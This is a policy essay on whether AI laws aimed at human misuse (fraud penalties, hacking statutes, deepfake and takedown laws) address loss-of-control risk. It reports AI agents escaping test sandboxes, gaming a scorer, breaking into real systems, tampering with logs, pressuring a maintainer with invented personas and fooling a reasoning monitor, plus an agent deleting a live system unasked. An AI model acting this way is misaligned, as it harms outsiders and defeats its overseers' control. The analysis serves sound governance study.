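# AI laws that target human misuse and leave loss-of-control risk in place

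## Misuse, loss of control and the five remedies

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) have to deal with two sources of harm. People can use an AI system to do damage on purpose, and an AI system can also do damage by pursuing something its developer and users did not intend. When a case of deliberate harm makes the news, lawmakers tend to choose one of five remedies: penalties for harmful use, special crimes for deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video of real people), labels on AI-generated content, identity checks on customers, and filters on model outputs.

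These remedies are narrow, meaning that their drafters had human misuse in mind. A broader rule, such as a duty to report serious incidents whatever their cause, applies whether the harm starts with a person or with the AI system. Narrow remedies may also do something about an AI system acting on its own, so each one needs to be checked. Whether passing them makes a broader rule less likely is a separate and more political question.

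### What the terms mean

Misuse is harm that a person causes on purpose with the help of an AI system. In January 2024, shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in which an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, later admitted commissioning the call. The software did what its user wanted. The case involved a culprit with a motive, a customer of an AI company and a recording that investigators could trace, so all five remedies could apply.

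Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer adequately constrain what an AI system does. A small example occurred in December 2025 at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, and involved a coding agent, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. According to *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), the agent had a routine bug to fix and decided that the most efficient solution was to delete and rebuild the live system. It did this without being asked and caused a 13-hour outage.

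The term "loss of control" covers both an outage that ends the same day and the catastrophe that worries many researchers. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) cites a scale with three degrees. "Deviation" is mild and easy to interrupt, "bounded" loss of control is severe but can still be interrupted, and "strict" loss of control is severe and lasting. The AWS outage sits at or near the bottom of this scale. Governments have not settled on a definition of their own. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, found no shared framework for analysing such events and no clear threshold at which one should trigger an emergency response.

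A misaligned system pursues ends, or uses means, that its developer and users did not intend. Misalignment does not always lead to loss of control, since good enough safety measures might contain a misaligned system, though how far that holds for very capable systems is disputed. Reducing misalignment may also increase the risk of misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, point out that a person can carry out a harmful plan with an AI system only if the system reliably does what that person wants. Writing about hypothetical future systems that outperform humans at virtually every cognitive task, they argue that many current techniques for making AI follow human intentions plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse.

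### The incidents of summer 2026

Three organisations disclosed in July and August 2026 that AI agents had acted against real outsiders during cybersecurity tests. The tests were a common type in which an agent must retrieve secret information, the "flag", from a target machine. Evaluators usually run such tests with the model's safety filters off to find out the most it can do.

In July, OpenAI was testing an internal research model and its commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The company meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. The agents found ways to leave each other messages, reached the internet on July 8, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, between July 11 and 13. According to OpenAI's technical report, they obtained production credentials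 and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI traced the break-in to its own agents only on July 20. In a July 28 update to its first public account, OpenAI (2026) added that the research model was a prototype it had never intended to release.

OpenAI first said that the agents it was testing attacked Hugging Face to get the test solutions. METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that study AI risk, investigated at OpenAI's request. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of their figures, about 1,200 agents used the message board to help each other cheat, and 700 joined the attack. By then they could already produce the flags. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the investigators concluded the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Some tasks may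 have been impossible. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of them, which made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Some agents read the messages and declined to take part.

Anthropic disclosed three incidents on July 30 and found a fourth in August. They involved four Claude models and seven test runs. The prompts described a fictional scenario and said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) notes that the Claude models, unlike OpenAI's, did not have to exploit an unknown flaw to get online. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed anything until Anthropic contacted them.

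The worst of the four cases involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded malicious software to a public code library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into third-party accounts, then stopped when it realized they were real. When re-run from points along the same transcript, it mostly continued. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. The fourth case, involving Opus 4.7, is covered below.

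Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models' written reasoning treated the internet as part of a simulation. It retracted that description in September, after its researchers re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with stronger signs that the environment was real. The model stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way lets the task continue.

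The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, gave agents a security challenge on a simulated network and ran it 122 times across seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, so no agent had escaped. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it. A human maintainer spotted the code and rejected it.

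The test had faults. In some runs the prompt wrongly implied that no solution existed within the rules, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But agents did the same in some runs where they had everything they needed. In October, AISI (2026) repeated that the incident had caused no real-world harm and published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which replayed the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in versions where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

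Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely when nobody has told Claude to conduct a cyberattack, and AISI saw no clear sign of it outside testing. Anthropic and OpenAI also found that safeguards from their commercial products would have caught much of it. But developers routinely run tests like these before releasing a model, and for more than a week OpenAI's agents were doing things that the company neither wanted nor understood. That fits the definition of loss of control, although it was a brief and containable case.

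### Harms that are hard to sort

Opus 4.7 was told to hack a fictional company. A real company had the same name, and the model could reach it. In its reasoning, the model correctly identified the company as real but assumed that it was part of the exercise, and almost never questioned that assumption. The model attacked the company in four separate runs. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

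The incident lacks the purpose that defines misuse, because the people who instructed the AI system to break into something did not want a real company hurt. It is not quite disobedience either, since the prompt never said which systems were off limits and a human error had connected the test to the internet. One could reasonably call it careless testing. The best argument for calling it misalignment comes from a follow-up experiment. When Anthropic's researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so permission affected its behaviour, yet it had not checked whether it had permission.

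A case can also involve both misuse and loss of control, if someone with bad intentions starts an agent that then goes well beyond what they asked for. A workable rule is to ask whether anyone intended the harm that occurred. By that rule, Opus 4.7's attack counts as loss of control, with human negligence as a contributing cause. The rule does not settle who should be liable. The Record, reporting on the AISI case, noted that this run of incidents had raised questions about liability and disclosure standards.

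### How strong the evidence is

Uuk and colleagues published their review in October 2026, but they searched only for studies up to August 2025, on models available up to the middle of that year. They used published accounts of how control might fail to identify eight properties that would help a system escape control, such as strategic deception, self-preservation, and reward hacking (getting a high score by means the designers did not intend). They then graded 19 studies on whether the experiment measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory.

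Six of the eight properties were rated "weakly plausible". Autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep the copies running, was rated "speculative" because the two available studies disagreed. Situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, was rated "weakly implausible". These labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of the event. They also depend on how strictly the graders score the evidence. Under stricter scoring, only strategic deception stays at "weakly plausible". Under more generous scoring, strategic deception and agency (the ability to plan and pursue goals independently) rise to "highly plausible".

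The summer incidents are relevant to the review's main criticism, that no study did well on realism. AISI wrote that it had never before seen autonomy and deception so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. That should change the assessment somewhat, but less for the scenario most central to the review, an AI system that seeks power and resists correction. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task. OpenAI's account is a little less reassuring, since some of its agents dropped their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials for the group.

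Uuk and colleagues advise analyzing misuse and loss of control separately, because loss of control arises inside the system rather than from an outside user and so needs different countermeasures. The two cannot be separated completely, since persuasion and replication would also be useful to a human attacker. A broader rule can still cover both dangers, provided its drafters have checked that it works for each. Bollinger and colleagues doubt that existing frameworks would pass such a check. Risk-based regulation depends on someone being able to foresee the harm, and regulation adjusted through experience depends on the harm being reversible.

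### From training to harm

One way to see what a remedy can reach is to follow a model from its creation to the damage it might do.

| Stage | What happens | Remedy that takes hold here |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer shapes the model with data and rewards | None of the five |
| Internal use | The developer tests the model and puts it to work in-house | None by default; a filter can run here if the developer turns it on |
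| Release | The developer offers the model to others | None of the five directly |
| Customer access | A person or company signs up | Identity checks |
| Output | The model produces text, images, code or actions | Output filters, labels |
| Harm | Someone suffers damage | Penalties, deepfake crimes |

The remedies are concentrated near the bottom of the table. That makes sense for misuse, because an outside wrongdoer can do little with a model before getting access to it. But an agent can do harm much earlier. OpenAI's technical report describes a training run on May 13, two months before the Hugging Face break-in, in which an agent used a Hugging Face user's credential to look for a file it needed. The model had not finished training and had no customers.

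Three questions therefore decide how much a narrow remedy can do about loss of control.

1. **Does it need an ill-intentioned person or an outside customer to take hold?** In the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI cases there was neither. The people involved were employees or contractors running safety tests, and OpenAI itself wrote of "dangerous actions that no human directed".

2. **Does it apply during internal use?** In the broad sense that matters for law, internal use takes in everything a developer does with a model on its own account, training runs included. Some trouble shows up only there. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* draws attention to an admission in Anthropic's documents that the most worrying behaviour of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, emerged during monitored use inside the company, after a 24-hour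 review had cleared the way for it. OpenAI had not extended the safeguards on its public products to all of its internal tests.

3. **Does it still work if the model acts against it?** Human criminals evade rules too, but a model may be working against the very software that is supposed to watch it. OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with the logs of their own actions. The agent in AISI's test edited its earlier posts to look harmless once someone challenged them. Anthropic later tried out a monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage, and it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning persuaded it that the environment was simulated.

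A remedy can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, an output filter works the same way whether or not anyone has bad intentions, but it does nothing in a test where the evaluators have switched it off.

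## Penalties for people who use AI to do harm

The most direct response to misuse is to punish the person responsible. Lawmakers can create a new offence, set special penalties for an existing one when the offender used AI, or let a regulator impose civil fines, which need less proof than a criminal conviction and carry no prison term. These are all use-based rules, which depend on what somebody does with an AI system, regardless of how a company built it.

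### Recent US proposals

The *AI Fraud Deterrence Act*, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would add AI clauses to existing fraud laws. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, introduced it in November 2025, after impostors used AI to imitate the voices of the White House chief of staff and the secretary of state. Someone who commits mail or wire fraud "with the assistance of artificial intelligence" would face a fine of up to $1 million, up to 20 years in prison, or both. The limits would be $2 million and 30 years for AI-assisted bank fraud. They would be $1 million and three years for using AI to impersonate a federal official, with an exception for clearly labelled satire.

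The bill does not specify how much AI assistance counts, so a fraudster who used a chatbot to correct spelling might qualify. According to congress.wiki, a site that tracks legislation, investigators will likely face new difficulties proving that AI was involved. As of June 2026, the bill had not advanced since its introduction. AGORA's database of AI laws lists an earlier version of the *AI Fraud Deterrence Act*, from November 2024, as defunct.

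Other bills would create new offences. The Artificial Intelligence Scam Prevention Act, which two senators introduced in December 2025, would ban using AI to impersonate anyone with intent to defraud (Steptoe, 2026). In its August update, the law firm Steptoe also lists an AI Fraud Accountability Act against digital impersonation of real or imaginary people. In Kentucky, a state lawmaker wants to make clear that using AI is no defence to a criminal charge (Buczek, 2026).

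President Trump's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against anyone who "utilizes AI" to break into a computer, including people who use AI agents to do it. The same order leaves government review of the most capable models voluntary and states that nothing in the review provisions authorises a licensing requirement.

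### The arithmetic of deterrence

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker gave what became the standard account of how punishment deters. In its simplest form, a would-be offender compares the gain from a crime with the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it. The law deters if

*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the probability of punishment, *F* is the size of the penalty and *G* is the gain.

Suppose a scam would bring in $10,000 and the scammer has a 5% chance of being fined $500,000. The expected fine is 0.05 × $500,000 = $25,000, so a scammer who weighs it against the gain will not go ahead. With the same fine, the scam becomes profitable on average once the chance of punishment drops below 2%. If AI makes scammers harder to trace and the chance falls to 1%, the expected fine is only $5,000, and the fine would have to exceed $1 million to deter them.

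A fine can deter offenders only up to the amount they can pay. If a scammer owns $100,000 and has a 5% chance of being punished, the expected cost of even a very large fine is at most $5,000, so a scam that earns more than that is still worthwhile. Prison is useful partly because it also deters people with little money.

An AI system is an extreme case of an offender who cannot pay. It owns nothing, so a fine takes nothing from it, and courts do not treat it as a legal person they could convict. There is no good reason to think it fears prison, and it is unclear what prison would mean for software that can run in many copies at once. The penalty *F* is therefore zero, and so is the expected penalty *p* × *F*, however good the investigators are and however high the maximum fine is. The system can still have something to gain from an offence, since a higher test score apparently drove much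 of what OpenAI's agents did in July.

Shutting down or retraining a model might penalize it if it acts to preserve itself, but Uuk and colleagues found the evidence for self-preservation weak. Such a model would also have a reason to avoid detection, which lowers *p*. The developer decides whether to shut a model down, with or without a criminal statute.

Information that an act is prohibited may still influence a model, much as clues about permission did in Anthropic's experiment with Opus 4.7. But a developer can provide this information in the prompt or during training, and nothing in the experiment suggests that a heavier penalty would strengthen the effect.

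### Intent and the missing defendant

*AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion piece on Representative Lieu's website, says of the break-in at Hugging Face, "If a human had done the same thing ..." The law firm Mishcon de Reya largely agrees but points out that no individual operator directed the activity. This is a problem for prosecutors because most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind as well as a harmful act.

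The main US law on hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which appears in the U.S. Code as *Fraud and related activity in connection with computers*. Four of its offences are most relevant here.

| Offence | State of mind about the intrusion | State of mind about the damage | Usual maximum prison term, first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information from a computer | Intentional access | No damage needed | 1 year; 5 years if, for example, the motive was financial gain |
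| Sending harmful code or commands | Knowing transmission | Intentional | 10 years if losses reach $5,000 |
| Reckless damage after a break-in | Intentional access | Reckless | 5 years if losses reach $5,000 |
| Other damage after a break-in | Intentional access | None required | 1 year |

Three of the four offences require intentional access without authorisation, and the fourth requires a knowing transmission and intent to cause damage. None of them easily covers a person who does not know that a break-in is taking place.

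The leading precedent also involves a program that did more than its author expected. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, to demonstrate weaknesses in network security. He wanted it to spread quietly, so it checked whether a computer already had a copy. But Morris feared that administrators would keep the worm out by making their computers falsely report one, so he had it copy itself anyway every seventh time a computer reported a copy. He badly underestimated how often the worm would run this check, and machines crashed across the country. Dealing with the worm cost individual sites between $200 and more than $53,000.

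Morris argued that he had never meant to cause damage. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court upheld his conviction anyway, because the word "intentionally" in the statute applied to the access, not the damage. His sentence was three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

Under the ruling, a prosecutor in an AI case would not have to prove that the defendant intended the damage, only that the defendant intended the unauthorized access. Morris miscalculated how far the worm would spread, but he had designed it to enter computers where he had no account, partly by guessing passwords. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, had tried to keep their agents offline, and Anthropic's staff believed that Opus 4.7's target was fictional. According to the Senate report quoted in *Morris*, Congress did not want to punish "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless"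 access, and both AI cases look more like that than like a deliberate intrusion.

Some lawyers see more risk for the companies. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) suggest that a prosecutor could charge a developer with the reckless-damage offence. On this theory, a developer disregards a known risk if it tells a highly capable model to exploit software flaws, deliberately disables the safeguards and leaves some connection to outside networks. They also cite a 2021 case in which a court let a CFAA claim go ahead against the carmaker Porsche over a remote software update that caused unintended damage.

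Recklessness is enough only for the damage, so the prosecutor would still have to show that someone intended the access. In the Porsche case, the company had deliberately sent the update. The theory would be stronger if a developer had knowingly let an agent continue after learning that it was inside someone else's system.

The company might be guilty even if none of its employees is. The CFAA's definition of a "person" includes corporations. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* discusses *New York Central*, a 1909 Supreme Court decision that made corporations criminally liable for what employees do within the scope of their work and at least partly for the company's benefit. A court could in principle extend this rule to AI agents, but it would have to decide whether software can form an intent, and whether attacking Hugging Face was within the scope of the agent's work when its assigned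 task was to attack something else.

That definition also ends with the words "legal or other entity", but the phrase follows a list of organisations, which weakens any argument that it covers AI systems. Even if an AI system were convicted, a court would have no useful penalty to impose on it.

The Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that, according to several law firms, no court has yet decided how to find intent when a program causes the intrusion. On August 5, 2026, a federal appeals court ruled that Amazon was unlikely to win a Computer Fraud and Abuse Act claim against the AI company Perplexity, whose agents had covertly accessed Amazon customers' accounts. But those agents were acting for human users, so the ruling does not settle how the law applies when nobody asked for the access.

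Crimes that require only recklessness, such as some kinds of homicide, would be easier to apply if an AI system killed someone, but Just Security's examples show that even these are hard to prove. Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide after three people died in a fire in a Pinto, which had a known fuel tank flaw, but the jury acquitted the company. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber and instead charged the backup driver, who had been streaming a television show.

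Prosecutors won a conviction against Marjorie Knoller, a Californian whose dogs killed a neighbour after she had ignored repeated warnings and about 30 earlier incidents. If courts apply the same reasoning to AI, each publicly known break-in will make the next one harder to excuse. In 2027, a developer that repeated OpenAI's test setup could not easily claim that the result was unforeseeable.

Victims can also sue, and they need less proof than a prosecutor does. The CFAA lets someone who has suffered a loss seek compensation from the violator, but it bars claims for "negligent design" of software, which is perhaps the most natural complaint about a misaligned system. A victim would probably have to rely on ordinary negligence law instead. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a dispute over whether companies should pay for any harm their agents cause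 (strict liability) or only when they failed to take reasonable precautions. In its example, an Australian asked an agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. The user had not asked for a hack, so longer prison sentences for hackers would probably not have prevented it.

### Proposals to close the gap

Just Security raises the idea of punishing AI systems themselves as an open question about future superintelligence, along with what the punishment would be. Deleting or confining a dangerous system could prevent further harm, but this is closer to a product recall than to a criminal sentence, and it does not depend on proving guilt. The CFAA already has a rough equivalent, since a court must order a convicted offender to give up personal property used in the crime. Perhaps that could include a model or the computers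 it runs on. But the order requires a convicted human or company, so it does not help when there is no one to prosecute.

Attributing the system's acts to the company behind it is more promising and has some precedent in civil law. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal found Air Canada liable after its website chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity.

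Attribution also makes deterrence possible again, because a company has assets and can plan ahead. Suppose a fully sealed test environment costs $2 million more than an ordinary one, and the ordinary one carries a 10% chance of a break-in that ends in a $50 million penalty. The expected penalty is $5 million, so the company should pay for the sealed environment. If the law excuses every break-in that no human intended, the expected penalty is close to zero and the ordinary environment is the cheaper choice.

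Liability works less well for the largest harms. A company worth $1 trillion cannot pay for $10 trillion in damage, just as a scammer with $100,000 cannot pay a $500,000 fine. And if humans permanently lost control of AI, there might be no functioning court to collect damages. Liability can therefore encourage care against incidents like those of 2026, but it probably gives too little protection against a catastrophe.

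Another approach is to make the careless act a crime. Mishcon de Reya, discussing Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, identifies a possible gap over whether it should be an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real cyber harm. Such an offence would not require intent to break into a computer. But a law limited to "release" might not cover OpenAI's unreleased research model, so the offence would also need to cover training and testing.

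Florida's attorney general wants criminal penalties for technology companies whose AI products people use to facilitate crimes, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* (2026). That would be a big change from the usual rule that a supplier must intend to help the criminal to be guilty. Just Security recounts a case in which the government accused FedEx of shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies despite repeated warnings, then dropped the charges four days into the trial. The Florida proposal still seems to assume that someone commits a crime with the product. If an AI agent acts on its own and no human has committed a crime, it is unclear whether the company has facilitated one.

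TechSpot's *New Bernie Sanders bill would ban superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that developers could face up to 20 years in prison under the senator's bill. Like the fraud bills, it relies on the threat of prison, but it is a broader rule in the sense used here because it penalizes building a system and does not depend on finding a malicious user.

### Regulating uses, models or companies

Supporters of use-based rules argue that laws on how to build a model regulate the wrong thing. The venture capital firm a16z, an investor in AI companies, compares AI to a hammer, arguing that the law punishes people who hurt others with hammers and that nobody thinks making hammers needs a special legal regime. The comparison works for fraud but is less convincing for an AI agent, which, unlike a hammer, can act without a person directing each step.

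*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues for placing most defences where attackers strike, using tools such as email scanners and lists of blocked websites, because harm depends on context outside the model. For example, a phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link, can look exactly like a normal work email. The harmful part is on the linked page, which the model never sees, so a model could only avoid writing phishing emails by refusing to write emails at all.

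A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that passing a test before release proves little about later safety, because regulators cannot foresee every task, tool and setting. It proposes continuous evaluation in real use, modelled on how governments regulate human activities such as driving and medicine.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that their essay is mainly about misuse and that its argument applies "less strongly" to accidents and reward hacking. The summer incidents support that caution. Context did matter, since the same models could not have reached anyone from a properly sealed environment. But the phishing argument depends on the model lacking information that its user has, and Opus 4.7 attacked its target even though it had recognised the target as real. Missing context was not the source of the danger, so changing how the developer trains and tests the model might well have helped.

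*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argues that use-based rules are a poor fit for deception and misalignment. These dangers can appear during training, before there is any use to regulate. If they appear later, their source is still in the model, where ordinary users can neither see it nor fix it. The user may even be the victim, and rules on responsible use would not protect a customer whose AI system was blackmailing him.

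They also dispute that use-based rules are easier on business. A 2025 Texas bill would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that materially affect jobs, loans or medical care. They think a small firm that advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to file an assessment of the platform's algorithm. *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, from Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, had already made the point that rules about use sound market-friendly but often cover far more activity.

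But Ball and Ramakrishnan do not want to regulate individual models either. Laws often define a dangerous model by the computing power used to train it, and they think this measure is becoming unreliable. OpenAI's o1-mini was small but beat many larger models at mathematics and coding, and dozens of small models working together could be riskier than one big one. Rules about models also do not address the theft of research secrets or sabotage by staff.

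Their alternative is to regulate the company. A law might apply to any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research, and could then cover how it trains, tests, guards and uses all its systems. This deals well with internal use, where the summer incidents happened. But developers that spend less, and people running stolen or freely downloadable models, would fall below the spending threshold. The proposal identifies who should be responsible but mostly leaves open what they would have to do, so it doesn't show that any particular duty would prevent a break-in.

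Supporters of use-based rules can best reply that a developer running its own model is also a user. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede part of this. They write that if an AI company used its model to trade on financial markets, use-based rules could address some of the risks, as they would for any other trader. Rules about critical settings can also cover developers. For example, a requirement that a human approve the deletion of a live system would have applied to Amazon's coding agent in December 2025, whether the agent was misaligned or simply wrong.

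Use-based regulation can help address loss of control if it sets safety requirements in advance and does not just punish people afterwards. Defences at the target also help. The volunteer who rejected the malicious code in AISI's test did not need to know whether a person or an AI system had written it.

The reply is weaker when an agent leaves the setting where someone put it to use. OpenAI was not operating Hugging Face's servers, and its agents were supposed to be solving a test. Rules for hosting companies could have required Hugging Face to improve its security, but not OpenAI to contain its agents. Supporters could count training and testing as regulated uses, which would cover the July break-in. But that would give up most of what they wanted from the approach, which was to let developers build and experiment without rules aimed at them.

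## Deepfake crimes and takedown duties

Deepfake laws are also use-based rules, but they are much narrower than a fraud statute. Each covers a certain kind of fake image or recording of a real person, and most recent ones concern sexual images.

### The Grok episode

On December 29, 2025, Elon Musk's social network X introduced a feature that let users alter real photos with Grok, the chatbot made by his AI company xAI. Users flooded Grok's account with requests to undress women and children, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually, and Grok posted the results publicly.

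The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in nine days and estimated that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images, of which about 23,000 showed children. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok made between December 29 and January 9 (Engadget, *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*) and, with the help of AI, classified 12,995 of them as sexualised (The Decoder, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*). The nonprofit's total is higher partly because it includes men and children and covers a slightly longer period.

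In a sample that large, chance could shift the 65% share by less than one percentage point. The figure for children is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so chance could move it by a fifth in either direction. Neither estimate is a count of illegal images, and the word "sexualised" creates more uncertainty than chance does because it probably covers many pictures of people in swimwear or underwear.

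X limited the feature to paying users on January 9 and added technical restrictions on January 14, according to a news report on Newswav. The standalone Grok app reportedly continued to undress people in images. Musk, who had joined in by asking Grok for a picture of himself in a bikini, later said that people who used Grok to make illegal images of children would "suffer consequences". Masnick, Beadon and Pfefferkorn, who write for the blog Techdirt, report that police then arrested several users, in some cases after X had reported them, that a number of people sued xAI, and that xAI sued a user in July 2026.

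This was misuse, since users asked for the images that Grok generated. But xAI had built the feature and was able to restrict it within days. A law could therefore target either the user who requested an image or the company that supplied the tool, and the American and European laws differ mainly in which one they target.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The main US law on such images, the U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), had already been in force since May 19, 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service, it creates new crimes for publishing intimate images without consent and requires platforms to remove such images on request. The crimes applied at once, but platforms had a year to prepare, so X was not yet under the removal duty when Grok's images appeared.

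To convict someone over an AI-made image of an adult, a prosecutor must prove five things:

1. The defendant knowingly published the image through an online service.
2. It is an intimate image of an identifiable person, and a reasonable viewer could not tell it from a real one.
3. The person did not consent to its publication and had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting.
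4. What it shows is not a matter of public concern.
5. The defendant meant to cause harm, or the publication did cause psychological, financial or reputational harm.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not always require prosecutors to prove intent to harm. If the image shows a minor, they must prove an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse someone sexually. The maximum sentence is two years, or three if the victim is a minor. Threatening to publish a fake carries up to 18 months, or 30 if the victim is a minor. Making a fake and keeping it private is not a crime under the Act.

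Grok's images do not fit this list well. A realistic picture of a woman in a bikini she never wore may humiliate her, but it does not show what the law counts as intimate. It is also unclear who published the images, because Grok's own account posted them. A prosecutor could argue that the user who typed the request published the image through Grok, but the Act has no provision on chatbots that post on request.

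The second part of the Act covers platforms that serve the public and mainly host material from their users, as well as any site that regularly publishes intimate images without consent. It exempts email and internet access providers. An app that makes a fake nude and delivers it only to the customer is probably not covered either, because it hosts nothing for others to see.

To request removal, the person in the image or a representative sends the platform a written notice. The notice must include a signature, enough information to find the image, a brief statement of good-faith belief that the person did not consent, and contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to remove any identical copies it knows of. A cropped or recoloured version may need a new notice. The Act protects platforms from liability if they remove a lawful image in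 good faith, and it gives the person who posted the image no procedure for objecting. Platforms therefore have good reason to delete when in doubt. This helps victims, but platforms will probably also remove some lawful material.

A takedown deadline that starts with a notice is slow compared with the speed of generation. Engadget reported that Grok generated about 190 sexualised images a minute, before the removal duty applied to X. At that rate, a chatbot would make about 547,000 more in the 48 hours the Act now gives a platform to act on a notice.

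Federal prosecutors enforce the criminal provisions. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, enforces the platforms' takedown duties and treats violations as unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC (2026) began enforcing these duties in May 2026 and sent warning letters to a dozen websites that month. In September it published advice for victims, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which directs them to a complaint site if a platform misses the deadline.

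The same month, James Strahler became the first person sentenced under the Act. Cole (2026) reports in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that he got 15 years for crimes involving real and AI-generated sexual images and threats of violence against many victims. The Act allows at most three years for each offence, so his other crimes probably account for much of that sentence.

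### What victims gain

These laws exist to help the people in the images, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act is a real improvement for them. The takedown duty is probably its most useful part, because a victim does not have to find out who made the image, pay a lawyer or wait for a trial. An image removed within two days will usually reach fewer people than one that stays up. If prosecutors win a conviction, the court must order the offender to compensate the victim.

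Two further bills would let victims act for themselves. Since 2022, federal law has allowed people to sue over real intimate images shared without their consent. The DEFIANCE Act would extend this right to sexual deepfakes. A victim could sue anyone who shared one, or who made one intending to share it, if that person knew or recklessly ignored that the victim had not consented. Damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake was connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment. A lawsuit helps only if the victim can find the culprit and the culprit can pay. Suing the company behind the tool would be harder, since it rarely knows whether the person in a picture consented.

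The NO FAKES Act, which goes beyond sexual images, would give everyone a right to control realistic digital replicas of their own voice and likeness, with exceptions for uses such as news reporting and satire. A singer could sue over a fake song, and the Biden robocall in New Hampshire is the sort of imitation the bill is meant to address. The bill also includes a takedown process and would make companies liable for products whose main purpose is to produce unauthorised replicas of particular people. A general-purpose model would not normally meet that test, because imitating voices is only one of its many uses.

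### The EU ban on nudification apps

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, to ban systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since December 2, 2026. It binds the provider, the company that puts a system on the market or into service, in two situations.

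The ban covers apps whose purpose is to make such images. It also covers general-purpose tools if the system's design makes such images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks adequate safeguards to prevent them reliably and to correct misuse that comes to light. Grok's photo feature, as it worked in its first days, may be an example, at least where it exposed intimate parts. The bikini pictures would again be lawful, because the ban does not cover partial nudity that leaves intimate parts hidden.

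The preamble to the European Union's regulation lists safeguards a provider might use. Some, such as filters and systems for detecting abuse, work on the finished product. Others, such as cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse, change the model itself. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely.

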